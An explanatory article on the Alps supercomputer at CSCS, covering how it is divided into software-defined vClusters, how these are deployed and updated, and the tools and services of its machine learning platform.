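# The Alps supercomputer at CSCS: software-defined clusters (vClusters) and the machine learning platform

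## Why CSCS divided one supercomputer among several communities

Alps is the main supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of ETH Zurich in Lugano that provides large computing resources to researchers in Switzerland and abroad. CSCS installed it in stages between 2020 and 2024 to replace an older machine, Piz Daint. A traditional supercomputer offers all users the same software and services. CSCS instead uses software to divide Alps into clusters, which it calls versatile software-defined clusters, or vClusters, and equips each for a particular community, such as weather forecasters, climate researchers, physicists or developers of AI models.

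CSCS staff members Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess (2025) give the fullest explanation of this choice in *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure*. They know the old machine firsthand, but their paper also presents their replacement for it, which is a reason to read their criticism of the old machine as one party's account.

### How a supercomputer works

High-performance computing (HPC) means running large calculations on many tightly connected computers at once. Each computer, called a node, has its own processors and memory. Nodes often also have graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations in parallel.

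A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns some to each node. Air moves from block to block, so the nodes must exchange results at every step of the simulation, and a slow network would leave them idle. Alps uses the Slingshot network, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). According to *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)*, a set of CSCS slides by Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues, each GPU in the largest group of nodes has its own 25-gigabyte-per-second link to Slingshot. Two GPUs in the same node exchange data six times as fast, so programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic within a node.

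Nodes also need common storage. Lustre, the shared file system that holds most data on Alps, spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of nodes can read them at the same time. But one program that uses Lustre badly can slow file access for everyone.

Slurm, the scheduler on most of Alps, decides when each job runs. Researchers submit a script that states how many nodes a job needs and for how long, rather than picking a node and starting a program on it themselves. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample script that requests 64 nodes with four processes on each. Slurm holds such a job in a queue until 64 nodes are free, starts it, and takes the nodes back when the job ends or its time runs out. The main queue of CSCS's *Daint*, the Alps cluster that inherited the name of the old machine, limits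 jobs to 24 hours.

### The limits of Piz Daint

Piz Daint entered service in 2013 as Europe's fastest supercomputer, with a peak of seven petaflops (one petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second). ETH Zurich spent about 40 million francs on an upgrade in late 2016 that raised its peak above 25 petaflops, according to a fact sheet that Bianco and colleagues reproduce. Materials scientists, geophysicists, biologists and climate researchers all used the machine in the same configuration.

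The first problem Martinasso and colleagues describe is that the vendor delivered the operating system, compilers and numerical libraries as one large package, tuned to the hardware. Programs ran fast on it, but an update replaced many parts at once. Scientists then had to rebuild working programs and check again that they gave correct results. If the results were wrong, any of the new components might be the cause, and the support groups could disagree about whose problem it was. Code written for one vendor's package was also harder to move to another centre. Containers, which hold a program together with the software it needs, helped somewhat, but they required special tools and were poorly suited to developing and debugging programs.

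Everyone also had to use the same set of services. CSCS could not even choose its own version of Slurm freely, because which versions worked depended on the vendor's release schedule. Using a different scheduler was harder still, and using a Linux distribution with its own kernel was close to impossible. As a result, groups whose work differed from classic simulation had to adapt their methods to the machine. Some wanted to submit jobs from their own programs, some had thousands of small independent tasks, and others needed to work interactively.

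Repairs were also slow. The vendor shipped fixes for bugs and security holes in monthly or quarterly bundles, and CSCS engineers improvised workarounds until they arrived. The engineers then tested each bundle against important applications and often lost more time because it broke some of them. Installing a bundle meant shutting down the whole machine for hours or days, so chemists could lose computing time to a repair that only climate modellers needed.

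These faults made one another worse. In a tightly integrated package, a small repair requires a large update, and on a machine with one configuration, a large update interrupts every user's work. Martinasso and colleagues don't count the lost hours or broken applications, so it is hard to say how much research time was lost. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, who is responsible for the user programme at CSCS, described the intended change in Netzwoche's *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026), a text by an ETH writer, saying that CSCS now adapts the supercomputer to researchers, who used to adapt to it.

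### Why CSCS did not virtualise the machine

Commercial cloud providers had long served customers with different needs on the same hardware. They run a hypervisor, a program that makes one physical computer behave like several virtual ones, and each customer chooses the operating system and software for their own virtual machine.

The extra layer that virtualisation adds is a problem for a supercomputer because large simulations and AI training runs depend on direct access to the GPUs and the network. When thousands of nodes advance in step, a delay on one holds up the rest. Martinasso and colleagues reject virtualisation because, they say, it cannot ensure high performance. They report no measurements of the loss, so how much virtualisation would slow hardware like that of Alps remains an open question.

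CSCS kept other parts of the cloud model. Its engineers define services in text files and deploy them automatically, and they group machines by label regardless of their location in the building. They can do this because the compute nodes and the main storage systems all attach to the same network as independent endpoints. A vCluster consists of whole physical nodes, with the operating system running directly on them. This division is coarser than in a cloud, where a provider can sell a fraction of a computer, but programs run without a hypervisor.

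The idea of dividing one machine among several communities predates the hardware. Bianco and colleagues trace their drawing of specialised clusters on a common network to a meeting in Seattle in October 2019. They say two cases shaped the specification: the climate and weather community, which had very large and varied data, and the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre that had to run its own user programme on the machine. AI research was not one of these cases, although it now has the largest share of the GPUs.

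### The hardware of Alps

By far the largest part of Alps is its 2,688 nodes with four GH200 modules each, or 10,752 GPUs in all. The GH200, NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module, joins a 72-core processor to a GPU and lets the two share memory. CSCS's *Alps Hardware* also lists 1,024 nodes with AMD Rome processors and no GPUs, 144 with NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs, 128 with AMD MI300A accelerators, and 24 with AMD MI250X accelerators. Electrical power limited the design, so CSCS left one slot in eight empty in the GH200 cabinets to give each remaining GPU more power.

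Alps ranked tenth in the November 2026 Top500 with 434.9 petaflops, according to Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026). The Top500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The leader, the Chinese machine Lineshine, is about five times as fast as Alps. Alps ranked seventh two years earlier with practically the same score, and it fell because others built faster machines. The score measures the GH200 nodes working as a single computer, but most users don't use them that way.

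Alps has four storage systems. The largest, Capstor, has 8,480 hard disks and about 100 petabytes (PB) of usable space, and is good at reading and writing long files from end to end. A smaller system, Iopsstor, uses flash drives. Its top reading speed is lower than Capstor's, but it can handle more read operations per second. CSCS's *Alps Storage* lists 8.6 million for Iopsstor and 1.5 million for Capstor. This matters for programs that read data from scattered locations. A third system, of 1 PB, holds home directories, and CSCS has recently added a fourth, of 10 PB, for temporary files.

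Published figures for the flash tier differ. Martinasso and colleagues (2025) gave 3 PB, while *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 PB. The timeline in CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* lists an addition of "5 + 1 PB" of solid-state storage in October 2023, so the higher figure does not appear to reflect a later expansion. The current documentation lists 7.2 PB of raw flash, with two copies of everything stored, which would leave about 3.6 PB for data. The 3 PB figure is therefore probably closer to what users can fill.

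### The platforms and their shares

CSCS groups one or more vClusters into a platform for each community. Three platforms hold most of the GH200 nodes. The table compares the approximate node counts that Martinasso and colleagues reported in 2025 with those on CSCS's pages for Clariden, Daint and Santis, whose change logs run to August or September 2026. The percentages are shares of all 2,688 GH200 nodes.

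| Platform | Main cluster | 2025 paper | 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Clariden | 1,300 (48%) | 1,200 (45%) |
| General science (User Lab) | Daint | 600 (22%) | 1,022 (38%) |
| Climate and weather | Santis | 500 (19%) | 302 (11%) |

Machine learning had nearly half of the GH200 nodes in 2025 and has only slightly less now. The 2025 figures are uncertain, so the large transfer from climate research to general science suggested by the other two rows may not be real. The change log for Daint lists 1,018 nodes in March 2025, but two months later Martinasso and colleagues presented a figure of 600 for the same platform. If Daint had 1,018 nodes while the other two platforms had 1,300 and 500, the total would exceed the number of GH200 nodes in Alps. An undated page by C2SM, a Swiss climate modelling centre, gives a different size for Santis, about 430 nodes. Some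 of these discrepancies follow from the design, which lets CSCS move nodes between clusters by changing their labels. CSCS can also lend out more nodes than any one platform holds. One computation that won the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, ran on 1,936 GH200 nodes of Alps.

The User Lab directly succeeds Piz Daint. Research groups from Switzerland and abroad submit proposals to compete for time on it. It includes Rome nodes for programs that do not use GPUs. The climate and weather platform serves EXCLAIM, a project that simulates the global climate at a resolution of about a kilometre. In 2025 the platform had 60 PB of storage.

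Digital Journal's *Swiss researchers hoard vast trove of NASA climate data* (2026) reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had copied around 100 PB of NASA climate data to CSCS by July 2026. According to Netzwoche's *ETH Zürich holt Nasa-Daten in die Schweiz* (2026), they want to train AI models for weather and climate prediction, and doubts about the future of American data services made the project more urgent. The copy is about as large as Capstor's entire capacity, so Capstor could hardly hold it alongside other users' files.

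MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, has its own platform of about 100 A100 nodes, divided into one vCluster for daily forecasts and another for research and development. A late forecast is useless, so CSCS has agreed to strict terms on availability and speed, and an extension of Alps on the campus of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, serves as a fallback. The case for separation is strongest here, because an update for physicists must never stop the weather forecast.

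The Paul Scherrer Institute operates X-ray, neutron and muon sources whose instruments produce more data than its own computers could process. It has begun moving its clusters to Alps as a platform named Merlin7. In 2025 CSCS was also preparing platforms for the Large Hadron Collider's computing grid, two international telescope projects (the Cherenkov Telescope Array and the Square Kilometre Array), and Materials Cloud, a materials science service.

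### Who controls what

CSCS uses the word "tenant" for an organisation that runs or manages its own platform on Alps. Martinasso and colleagues distinguish tenants by their level of control. MeteoSwiss, for example, manages its forecasting services, while CSCS provides and operates the underlying platform.

The Paul Scherrer Institute controls much more of its cluster than MeteoSwiss does. It manages its own users and has full control of its nodes, which it can configure and reboot. *The First Tenant-Managed ALPS vCluster* (Harake, 2023) explains that the institute's administrators can also rebuild the operating system image and redeploy the cluster without asking CSCS. A separate virtual network uses the institute's own IP addresses, so the nodes in Lugano behave like part of its local computer centre. CSCS's *Alps Infrastructure* defines tenants as having privileged access to nodes and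 deploying their own services, which fits the institute better than it fits MeteoSwiss.

It is less clear who runs the machine learning platform. Martinasso and colleagues write that it is managed by the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by ETH Zurich and EPFL. But CSCS's *Alps Clusters* lists it among the platforms "fully operated by CSCS", along with the general science and climate platforms.

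Both descriptions are accurate if managing means deciding who may compute and for what purpose. When the Swiss AI Initiative began, CSCS gave it more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, according to the initiative. The initiative now runs its own calls for proposals and awarded 8.5 million GPU hours in the round before its *4th Call for Large Projects*. It planned to distribute 10 to 20 million in 2026, according to its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026). Its needs have also influenced what CSCS engineers built for the platform, as Coles and colleagues acknowledge.

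CSCS handles the technical work of deploying and updating the clusters. Under its *Machine Learning Platform project policies*, CSCS treats each grant as a credit, charges jobs against it, and can adjust the storage that a project requests. The initiative therefore has much less technical control than the Paul Scherrer Institute, although its platform is far larger than that of MeteoSwiss. A research group applies to the initiative for GPU hours and relies on CSCS engineers to provide a cluster where it can use them.

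## How a vCluster is defined, deployed and maintained

A vCluster is a group of whole Alps nodes and the services that CSCS installs on them. Text files define the nodes and services, and an automated sequence of programs, called a pipeline, sets up the cluster from these files. In its user documentation, CSCS calls a deployed vCluster immutable, which means that engineers change settings by editing the files and running the pipeline again, rather than by hand on the nodes.

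Each service on a vCluster is called a vService. One vService installs Slurm, another mounts the file systems, and another lets users log in. *The evolution of Slurm at CSCS* (Oliva, 2024) defines vServices as small, independent and loosely coupled, so that engineers can change one without adapting the rest.

A vCluster resembles a virtual machine, a Slurm partition or a container, but differs from each. Unlike a virtual machine, it runs directly on physical nodes. A Slurm partition is a queue for some of the nodes that one Slurm installation manages, and everyone who uses that installation depends on the same version of Slurm. Each vCluster can have its own Slurm, or none. For example, the platforms that CSCS was preparing in 2025 for two telescope projects use Kubernetes, which keeps long-running services alive across many machines. Containers are smaller, and users run them on a vCluster.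 Loft Labs sells an unrelated product, also called vCluster, which creates lightweight Kubernetes clusters that run inside a larger one and share its machines.

### The three layers

The lowest layer, infrastructure, assigns nodes to a cluster and starts them. HPE's Cray System Management software (CSM) controls the Alps hardware. It can reboot a node, load an operating system onto it and give it a label. All nodes labeled "daint" belong to the Daint cluster. CSCS engineers work with CSM through Manta, a tool they wrote so that the same commands would also work with other management software. Manta also checks permissions, so an administrator can reboot only the nodes assigned to them.

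A node boots with a minimal image, a ready-made copy of the operating system with drivers and hardware libraries. *CSCS’ journey towards complete platform automation in a multi-tenant environment* (Dabin, Bonesana and Gila, 2025) explains that each image used to contain file system settings, Slurm and applications as well. Reconfiguring nodes took a long time, tenants needed different file systems, and the engineers who maintained the images could not be experts on every application. CSCS now builds one generic image for each type of hardware and adds everything else as vServices. Where a tenant needs isolation, the network switches confine its traffic to a separate virtual network.

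The second layer, service management, installs the vServices. Each vCluster has a manifest, a file of about 100 lines that lists 10 to 20 vServices. Each entry gives the location of a vService's code and the version to install. Engineers keep the manifest in Git, which records every change. The example manifest for Daint in Martinasso and colleagues' paper begins with CSCS's common settings and the label of the nodes, followed by the file systems to mount. Two vClusters can use different versions of the same vService, which was impossible with the single configuration of Piz Daint.

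Three programs carry out what the manifest specifies. Terraform compares the manifest with what is already running and sends the necessary changes to the other two. Nomad installs software on the compute nodes and starts it without a container. Kubernetes runs supporting programs on separate service nodes and restarts them if they fail.

*Cloud-Native Slurm Management on HPE Cray EX* (Cruz, Sopena and Peretti-Pezzi) explains why Slurm needs both Kubernetes and Nomad. Slurm's central controller, which allocates nodes to jobs, runs in a container under Kubernetes. An agent on every compute node starts and supervises the jobs. The agent needs direct control of the node's hardware and is hard to put in a container, so CSCS runs it through Nomad. It can start only once an authentication service is running. CSCS engineers wrote a software library to enforce this order, because a reboot could otherwise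 start the services in the wrong sequence.

The third layer, user environments, contains the tools researchers use. One of them, uenv, packs compilers, libraries or a complete application into a single file, which a user mounts when needed. In *Deploying Alternative User Environments on Alps*, Coles, Cumming and colleagues describe the delays that led CSCS to develop this method. With HPE's quarterly updates, they expected to wait three to six months between finding a fault and having a tested fix. With the new method, an engineer lists the packages needed in a text recipe, and a program builds them in about half an hour for a simple environment or over two hours for one that supports AMD GPUs. Scientists can keep using the finished file when CSCS updates other software, so they rebuild their programs less often.

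The environments performed as well as HPE's in CSCS's benchmarks, but they still depended on HPE's communication library, which programs use to exchange data between nodes. At the time, no other communication library had robust support for the Slingshot network. The library's source code was not public, so an engineer had to repackage it by hand for each release, which took about an hour.

Researchers can also bring their own software in containers, as is usual in machine learning. FirecREST, a web interface, lets other programs, such as workflow tools, submit jobs to Alps and transfer data. Researchers can work interactively through a Jupyter notebook in a browser.

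### Updating a vService

Engineers upgraded the uenv tool from version 9.2.0 to 10.0.1 on 17 June 2026, according to CSCS's change log. In the procedure that Martinasso et al. describe, an engineer starts such an upgrade by changing the version number in the manifest and submitting the change as a merge request. Colleagues review the change before it becomes part of the cluster's definition.

An operator then starts the integration pipeline, which builds a temporary version of the vCluster on a few nodes. ReFrame, a testing program, checks that the vServices work separately and together. If the tests pass, the pipeline removes the temporary cluster, and the operator can start the production pipeline. Terraform detects the new version number, and Nomad replaces uenv on the nodes of the real cluster. If the new version causes problems, engineers can restore the old version number and redeploy.

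CSCS can make some changes as rolling updates, in which the pipeline replaces a service while users keep working. Martinasso and colleagues call this one of the most notable achievements of their automation. Dabin and colleagues, presenting at the same conference in May 2025, however, marked automated rolling updates as "work in progress" and told co-workers to have changes ready for the next week's maintenance cycle. It seems likely that CSCS could update some services without interruption by then but did not yet do so routinely.

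Slurm needs more care than uenv because it manages jobs that are already running. According to Cruz and colleagues, engineers can change the controller's settings while the compute nodes keep working. To upgrade Slurm, engineers also have to move the compute nodes to the new version.

Rolling updates do not cover the network or the system management software, because all the vClusters share them. A network fault can therefore affect even tenants who control their own nodes. For example, *AWI updates* (Feichtinger, 2025) reports that large file transfers into the Paul Scherrer Institute's cluster caused growing congestion from the end of December 2024. CSCS reproduced the fault in every virtual network on Alps except the default one. In March 2025 the fault was still delaying the institute's move to full production, and CSCS planned to update Slingshot and rebuild the network.

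### When a node fails

Alps has thousands of nodes, and some fail while jobs are running. A vService checks each node at the start and end of every job. When it finds a fault, it starts a pipeline that tries to reboot the node through Manta. If the reboot doesn't help, the vService removes the node from Slurm and Nomad so that neither assigns it more work. An administrator then receives a repair request with the logs. After the repair, another pipeline returns the node to its cluster and reinstalls the vServices.

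These checks mainly protect the next job. If a node fails ten hours into a calculation, the check at the end of the job comes too late to help, and the researchers must restart from their last saved copy.

### Moving nodes and separating storage

CSCS moves a node to another vCluster by changing its label. *Automated Hardware-Aware Node Selection for Cluster Computing*, by Sopena Ballesteros, Chesi and colleagues, describes the considerable administrative work this took in 2024. An administrator looked up suitable nodes in an Excel spreadsheet, then moved each node's file from one cluster's folder in Git to another's. A script then changed the node's label in CSM, and the administrator updated the documentation.

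Sopena Ballesteros and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses nodes automatically. An administrator who types "a100:12" requests a cluster with twelve A100 GPUs. The program compares the request with what the cluster already has, scores the available nodes by how well they fit, and moves the best ones from a pool of spare nodes. If the pool has too few, the request fails. Nodes can also come from another vCluster, but only if its owners agree.

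In their April 2026 paper on training Apertus, Coles and colleagues still describe reassigning nodes as a manual process, though it allowed CSCS to lend the project extra nodes. This is much slower than a commercial cloud's automatic scaling. The delay may matter little when nodes are lent for weeks, but it makes manual reassignment a poor way to use nodes that are idle for an hour.

Separating the tenants' storage is harder than separating their nodes. In slides from 2025, Martinasso and colleagues describe storage on Alps as "not multitenant". In most cases, each vCluster mounts a different directory of the same Lustre file system. This keeps the files apart, but the directories still share disks and servers. CSCS can instead give a tenant its own storage system, but must then buy and run more hardware. Several vendors sell storage that software can divide among tenants, but when Martinasso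 and colleagues wrote in 2025, CSCS did not yet know whether such storage could match Lustre's speed.

### Rebuilding the weather service's cluster on Google Cloud

If text files fully define a vCluster, engineers should be able to build the same cluster on other hardware. A team at EPFL tested this by rebuilding the MeteoSwiss cluster on Google Cloud. *Shipping HPC Ecosystems Across Platforms* (Giraldo, Grivel and colleagues, 2025), their poster for the SC25 supercomputing conference, describes how they did it.

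The first step was to separate the parts of a vCluster's definition that depend on the hardware from the parts that do not. The vCluster definition requests general resources, such as two compute nodes, a network and shared storage. A library of modules, called the resource portability interface, translates each request into commands for a particular platform. To move the cluster to another cloud, engineers would write new modules for that cloud without changing the vCluster definition.

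To deploy the cluster, the team first set up services that several vClusters can share, including Nomad and a user directory, and then created the cluster itself with Slurm and the container software that the forecast needs. ICON, the weather model that MeteoSwiss uses, ran successfully on it. The team could remove the whole cluster quickly afterwards, which matters in a cloud that charges by the hour.

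The poster does not say how fast the model ran. Fourestey (2026), in *Full-stack HPC Mobility*, gives times for the same project, in which he took part. Setting up the shared services took about 23 minutes, and creating a vCluster took about seven more. He also compared how long a 33-hour forecast took on different systems:

| System | GPUs | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| EPFL's Kuma cluster, one node | 4 H100 | 38 minutes |
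| Alps extension in Lausanne | 4 or 8 A100 | 44 minutes |
| Google Cloud, one node | 8 A100 | 62 minutes |
| Google Cloud, two nodes | 8 A100 | 114 minutes |

It is unclear how many GPUs Alps used, because the slides describe the production system as two nodes of four GPUs each but label the measured time "single node". Even if Alps used eight GPUs, the same number as the two-node Google Cloud cluster, the Google cluster took about two and a half times as long. Fourestey attributes this to the cloud's network. Storage may also have contributed, since the faster Google configuration had local flash drives and the slower one used a shared file system.

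The measurements show that the same cluster definition can produce a much slower machine. Alex Upton, who led the wider project at CSCS, told Russo (2026) that switching between Google Cloud and Alps was now "effortless", which may be true of the software. MeteoSwiss also needs its forecasts on time, so the extension in Lausanne, which has the same kind of hardware and network as the main site, is a better fallback.

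### What the flexibility cost

CSCS operated 16 vClusters in the spring of 2025, and Dabin and colleagues expected to add eight in the second quarter. Engineers had used the system heavily, making about 900 merge requests for vServices in two years, but that count is little indication of whether users had fewer interruptions. CSCS has not published a comparison of downtime on Alps and Piz Daint.

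Engineers benefit most clearly from Git's record of who changed a service, when and why. Testing a change also doesn't require privileged access to the machine, so software developers and scientists can contribute improvements. Dabin and colleagues told their coworkers that they could either open a ticket and wait, or submit a merge request and have the repair ready for the next week's maintenance.

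But failures have become harder to trace. If a job crashes, the cause may lie in the hardware, the base image, a vService or the user's own container, and the relevant logs are in different places. Martinasso and colleagues report that this also complicated their dealings with vendors. Some of the difficulty may have come from the GH200 modules, which CSCS was the first to use on a large scale. CSCS introduced the modules and the new way of running clusters at the same time, so its experience does not show how much each contributed.

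Even a small cluster with few users takes a lot of work to maintain and test, unless it can share most of its vServices with other clusters. CSCS has responded by making the clusters more alike, which reduces this work but also limits how far it can adapt each one to its users.

System engineers at CSCS who used to configure machines directly now write code, tests and release notes, and Martinasso and colleagues acknowledge that many found this change hard. CSCS also reorganised its teams. Two groups of about 20 engineers each had done most of the work on Piz Daint, one supporting users and the other running the machine. By 2025 CSCS had 11 engineering teams, down from a peak of 14. Each team develops and maintains a particular set of services. An automated system sends each support ticket to the team it identifies as responsible.

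The 11 teams had about 100 engineers in total, including staff for power and cooling, security, and the optimisation of scientific programs. Not all of these staff would have belonged to the two earlier groups, so the totals do not show that Alps needs two and a half times as many people as Piz Daint. The reorganisation increased the need for coordination. Every quarter, all the engineers meet managers and partners for two days to agree on a plan and vote on how confident they are in it.

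### Replacing vendor software and sharing the technology

The vCluster system still depends on CSM, which CSCS plans to replace with OpenCHAMI. CSM is complex and works only with HPE's hardware, and its failures have affected compute nodes. OpenCHAMI is an open-source alternative that CSCS is developing with other computing centres and companies, including HPE. Sopena Ballesteros reported in *The state of OpenCHAMI at CSCS* (April 2026) that CSM was still managing Alps.

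OpenCHAMI could already boot nodes and group them, the two functions a vCluster depends on most. But it had no inventory of operating system images and no network manager, and its monitoring and access control were still in development. The plan for 2026 was to avoid shutting Alps down by running both systems side by side and moving the nodes gradually, starting with the clusters that CSCS runs itself.

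CSCS has made less visible progress in replacing Nomad and Terraform. Both are HashiCorp tools, and CSCS began looking at alternatives, such as the open-source tool Crossplane, after IBM acquired the company. Sopena Ballesteros's slides from April 2026 still show Nomad deploying the vServices. EPFL's version for Google Cloud also relies on HashiCorp's tools, so replacing them would require changes there too.

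In 2025 CSCS promised to release the complete vCluster technology as open-source software and to form a consortium of centres around it. Parts of the technology are already public, including Manta and the program that builds uenv files. The EPFL team also offered its code with the SC25 poster. Russo's April 2026 account of the project mentions neither a complete release nor a consortium.

EPFL is the only other centre known to have deployed vClusters. Russo reports that they run on EPFL's own cluster in Lausanne, where researchers can test programs before moving them to Alps. Since EPFL helped make the technology portable, its deployment is weak evidence of how easily an outside centre could adopt it. CSCS has also named Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, as a possible partner. Bristol helps develop OpenCHAMI, but CSCS has not reported any vClusters there.

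## What the machine learning platform provides

Swiss AI researchers gained early access to Alps in 2023, and CSCS soon saw that they needed more than a job queue and a shared file system. Schuppli and colleagues at CSCS report that many of the new users had never submitted a job through a scheduler, and mistakes on a shared machine can slow down other people's work. Their software also changed faster than a publicly funded centre could maintain it. The researchers also needed to run some programs permanently, such as experiment trackers. Under Slurm's time limits, they might have to keep reserving expensive GPU nodes for a program that an ordinary server could run.

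Storage also caused difficulties, because Lustre slows down when training reads small pieces of a dataset in random order. Keeping recent data in memory hardly helps, since a run usually reads each piece only once. CSCS's *Machine learning platform* now recommends the flash drives of Iopsstor for training data and the hard disks of Capstor for checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can restart. Both are temporary working space, and CSCS deletes files that nobody has opened for 14 days on Iopsstor or 30 days on Capstor. A project can also request an Iopsstor data cache, which has no such deadline and lets the whole team share one copy of a dataset.

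Schuppli and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to assess users' needs. They based their list of needs on early contact with the researchers and on CSCS's own development work, and they use it to introduce the tools that CSCS was already building.

### Clariden and Bristen

Researchers develop, train and fine-tune their models on Clariden, the platform's main cluster, which has about 1,200 GH200 nodes. According to CSCS, jobs on up to 128 nodes can run for up to 12 hours in the normal queue or 24 hours in the preemptable queue. The preemptable queue has more nodes, but Slurm may stop its jobs to make room for a high-priority one. A stopped job goes back into the queue only if its owner asked for this when submitting it. Selected projects use the high-priority queue for runs on more than 128 nodes, which can last up to three days. For quick tests, a debug queue offers one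 node for 90 minutes or two nodes for 45 minutes.

Bristen is much smaller, with 32 nodes of four A100 GPUs each. It has x86 processors, so it can run programs that don't work on the ARM processors of the GH200. Researchers use it to prepare data, evaluate models and run inference (using a trained model to answer requests). Coles and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that CSCS was moving Bristen to Kubernetes. CSCS's *Bristen* page still describes a Slurm cluster, so the move is either unfinished or undocumented.

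Each project has a budget of GPU hours. CSCS charges Swiss institutions 2.69 francs per node-hour in 2026, or about 0.67 francs per GPU hour. A small project lasts six months and typically receives up to 32,000 GPU hours, while a large one lasts a year and typically receives 500,000 or more. CSCS expects projects to use their hours evenly. A project with 6,000 GPU hours over six months, for example, should use about 1,000 a month and at least 500. If it uses only 200 in one month, it loses 300 and carries over 500. Projects with 100,000 GPU hours or more must use at least 85% of each month's expected amount. The rule encourages teams to keep the nodes busy, but a team that has to stop for a month to repair its data loses hours.

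### Running a job in a container

To run a job, a researcher first writes a short text file, the Environment Definition File, which tells Alps which container to use and which directories to make available inside it. This minimal version is adapted from Sarus Suite's *Environment Definition File (EDF)*, the documentation of CSCS's newer container tools:

```
image = "ghcr.io#sarus-suite/containerfiles-ci/transformers:latest-arm64"
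mounts = ["/iopsstor/scratch/data:/data"]
```

The first line names a container in an online registry. The second makes a directory on Iopsstor appear inside the container as `/data`. If the researcher saves the file as `train.toml` and has a training script in that directory, one command runs it on two nodes:

```
srun -N 2 --environment=./train.toml python /data/train.py
```

Slurm starts the container on both nodes. The only addition to an ordinary Slurm command is the `--environment` option, which CSCS's *Using the Container Engine* explains.

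A container normally isolates a program from the computer it runs on. This makes the program portable, but it also hides the drivers and network hardware that the program needs to run at full speed. CSCS solves this with hooks, small programs that run as the container starts. They insert the node's own GPU drivers and libfabric, the library through which programs use Slingshot. They also give the container access to the hardware devices and set the necessary network options. Researchers don't have to know which driver and library versions are installed on Alps.

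CSCS warns that the network hook works only if the program's communication library supports libfabric. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, can gain this support when the program starts, but some other libraries must be built with it. Users can switch a hook on or off with a line in the definition file. One optional hook opens a remote connection into the container, which lets researchers debug a program in the same environment where it will later run.

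CSCS lets users bring their own containers because machine learning researchers combine many libraries and change them often. Most researchers already know how to use containers, and NVIDIA publishes ready-made ones with common tools such as PyTorch. A team can also take its container to another computing centre or a commercial cloud. However, CSCS cannot test every combination of versions, so its engineers monitor the performance of a few widely used base containers. This catches many faults but leaves users to test less common combinations themselves.

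CSCS has been replacing Enroot, the program that ran the containers, with Podman. Coles and colleagues listed the switch as future work in April 2026, but the August update of Clariden's container software included Podman. Researchers still describe their containers in the same kind of file, so the change should require little work from them.

### Finding wasted GPU time

Researchers often judge a program by its GPU utilisation, the share of time in which the GPU was doing any work. A GPU has many processing units and counts as busy even if only a few are working, so a program can show 100% utilisation while leaving most of the GPU unused. CSCS's users complained that their programs' speed varied even though utilisation stayed constant.

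The GPU saturation scorer measures how much of the GPU a program uses. It records how many processing units are active, how heavily the program uses memory and how much data moves between GPUs, then condenses the results into a few simple indicators. NVIDIA's profiling tools give far more detail, but they slow down large jobs, and their output takes expertise to interpret.

Coles and colleagues described the scorer, which CSCS designed to help beginners, as a prototype in April 2026. CSCS now provides it as a program that records a job for a few minutes and produces a PDF, which helps the people who review applications for computing time check whether applicants use GPUs well. According to CSCS's *Job report*, the program will eventually replace an older reporting tool, but for now only Swiss AI proposals use it.

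Job-level monitoring helps researchers find out why a running job has slowed down. CSCS already collects GPU temperatures, memory errors, network traffic and file system performance from all of Alps. The new views select the data for one job and compare it with the load on the rest of the machine. Researchers can add their own measurements, such as the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed per second. An early version of the interface showed which parts of a model ran on which nodes and where those nodes were in the network. Commercial tracking services usually record only a few of a job's processes, so they can miss a slow node that delays the others.

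Sudden slowdowns during the training of Apertus made this work more urgent, because engineers had to gather data from many places before they could test an explanation. By April 2026, the engineers were organising the data into ready-made collections with interactive views. Coles and colleagues still described easier performance diagnosis as a near-term priority and did not report how much time the new views had saved.

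Node vetting checks the nodes just before a large run begins. If one node in a thousand were faulty, a job on 512 nodes would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. Unlike the general health check at the start of every job, vetting lets researchers choose tests and limits that suit their own program. The example that Schuppli and colleagues gave in 2025 rejects a node if:

- a GPU is hotter than 30 °C;
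- more than 0.2% of a GPU's memory is already in use;
- GPUs exchange data at less than 90 gigabytes per second.

The job can then stop before it wastes thousands of GPU hours, or continue without the bad nodes if the program allows it. Researchers may share the results with CSCS, which can remove nodes that fail repeatedly. CSCS was still developing the service in April 2026, and Coles and colleagues call it a temporary workaround until Alps becomes more reliable.

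### Alpernetes: permanent services beside the job queue

*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes Alpernetes, a Kubernetes cluster that CSCS built for programs that have to run continuously. It joins ordinary virtual machines to about a dozen Alps nodes. The Alps nodes run the models, and the virtual machines run the cluster's control software, databases and web pages. CSCS rejected virtualisation for large calculations, but it is convenient and adds little overhead for these lighter programs.

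To add an Alps node to a Kubernetes cluster, engineers define a vCluster for it and open a network connection to the virtual machines. An automated script then installs what Kubernetes needs. The node has no disk, so it loses its settings whenever it reboots and the script has to add it again. Engineers can move a node from one Kubernetes cluster to another without rebooting it, which helps them test new versions.

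Alpernetes gives each project a sandbox, a separate area where its members can install whatever services they want. They describe the services in a Git repository, and a program called Argo CD installs them and keeps them running as described. The pilot users, mainly members of the Swiss AI Initiative, have built coding assistants, AI agents and systems that look up documents before answering a question. Without the sandboxes, CSCS engineers would have to install each of these on request.

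The managed inference service is for researchers who only want to use a model. CSCS runs the model, and users send it requests over the internet with a personal key. Since September 2025, the service has also handled some of the requests to Public AI, an outside service that offers Apertus to the public.

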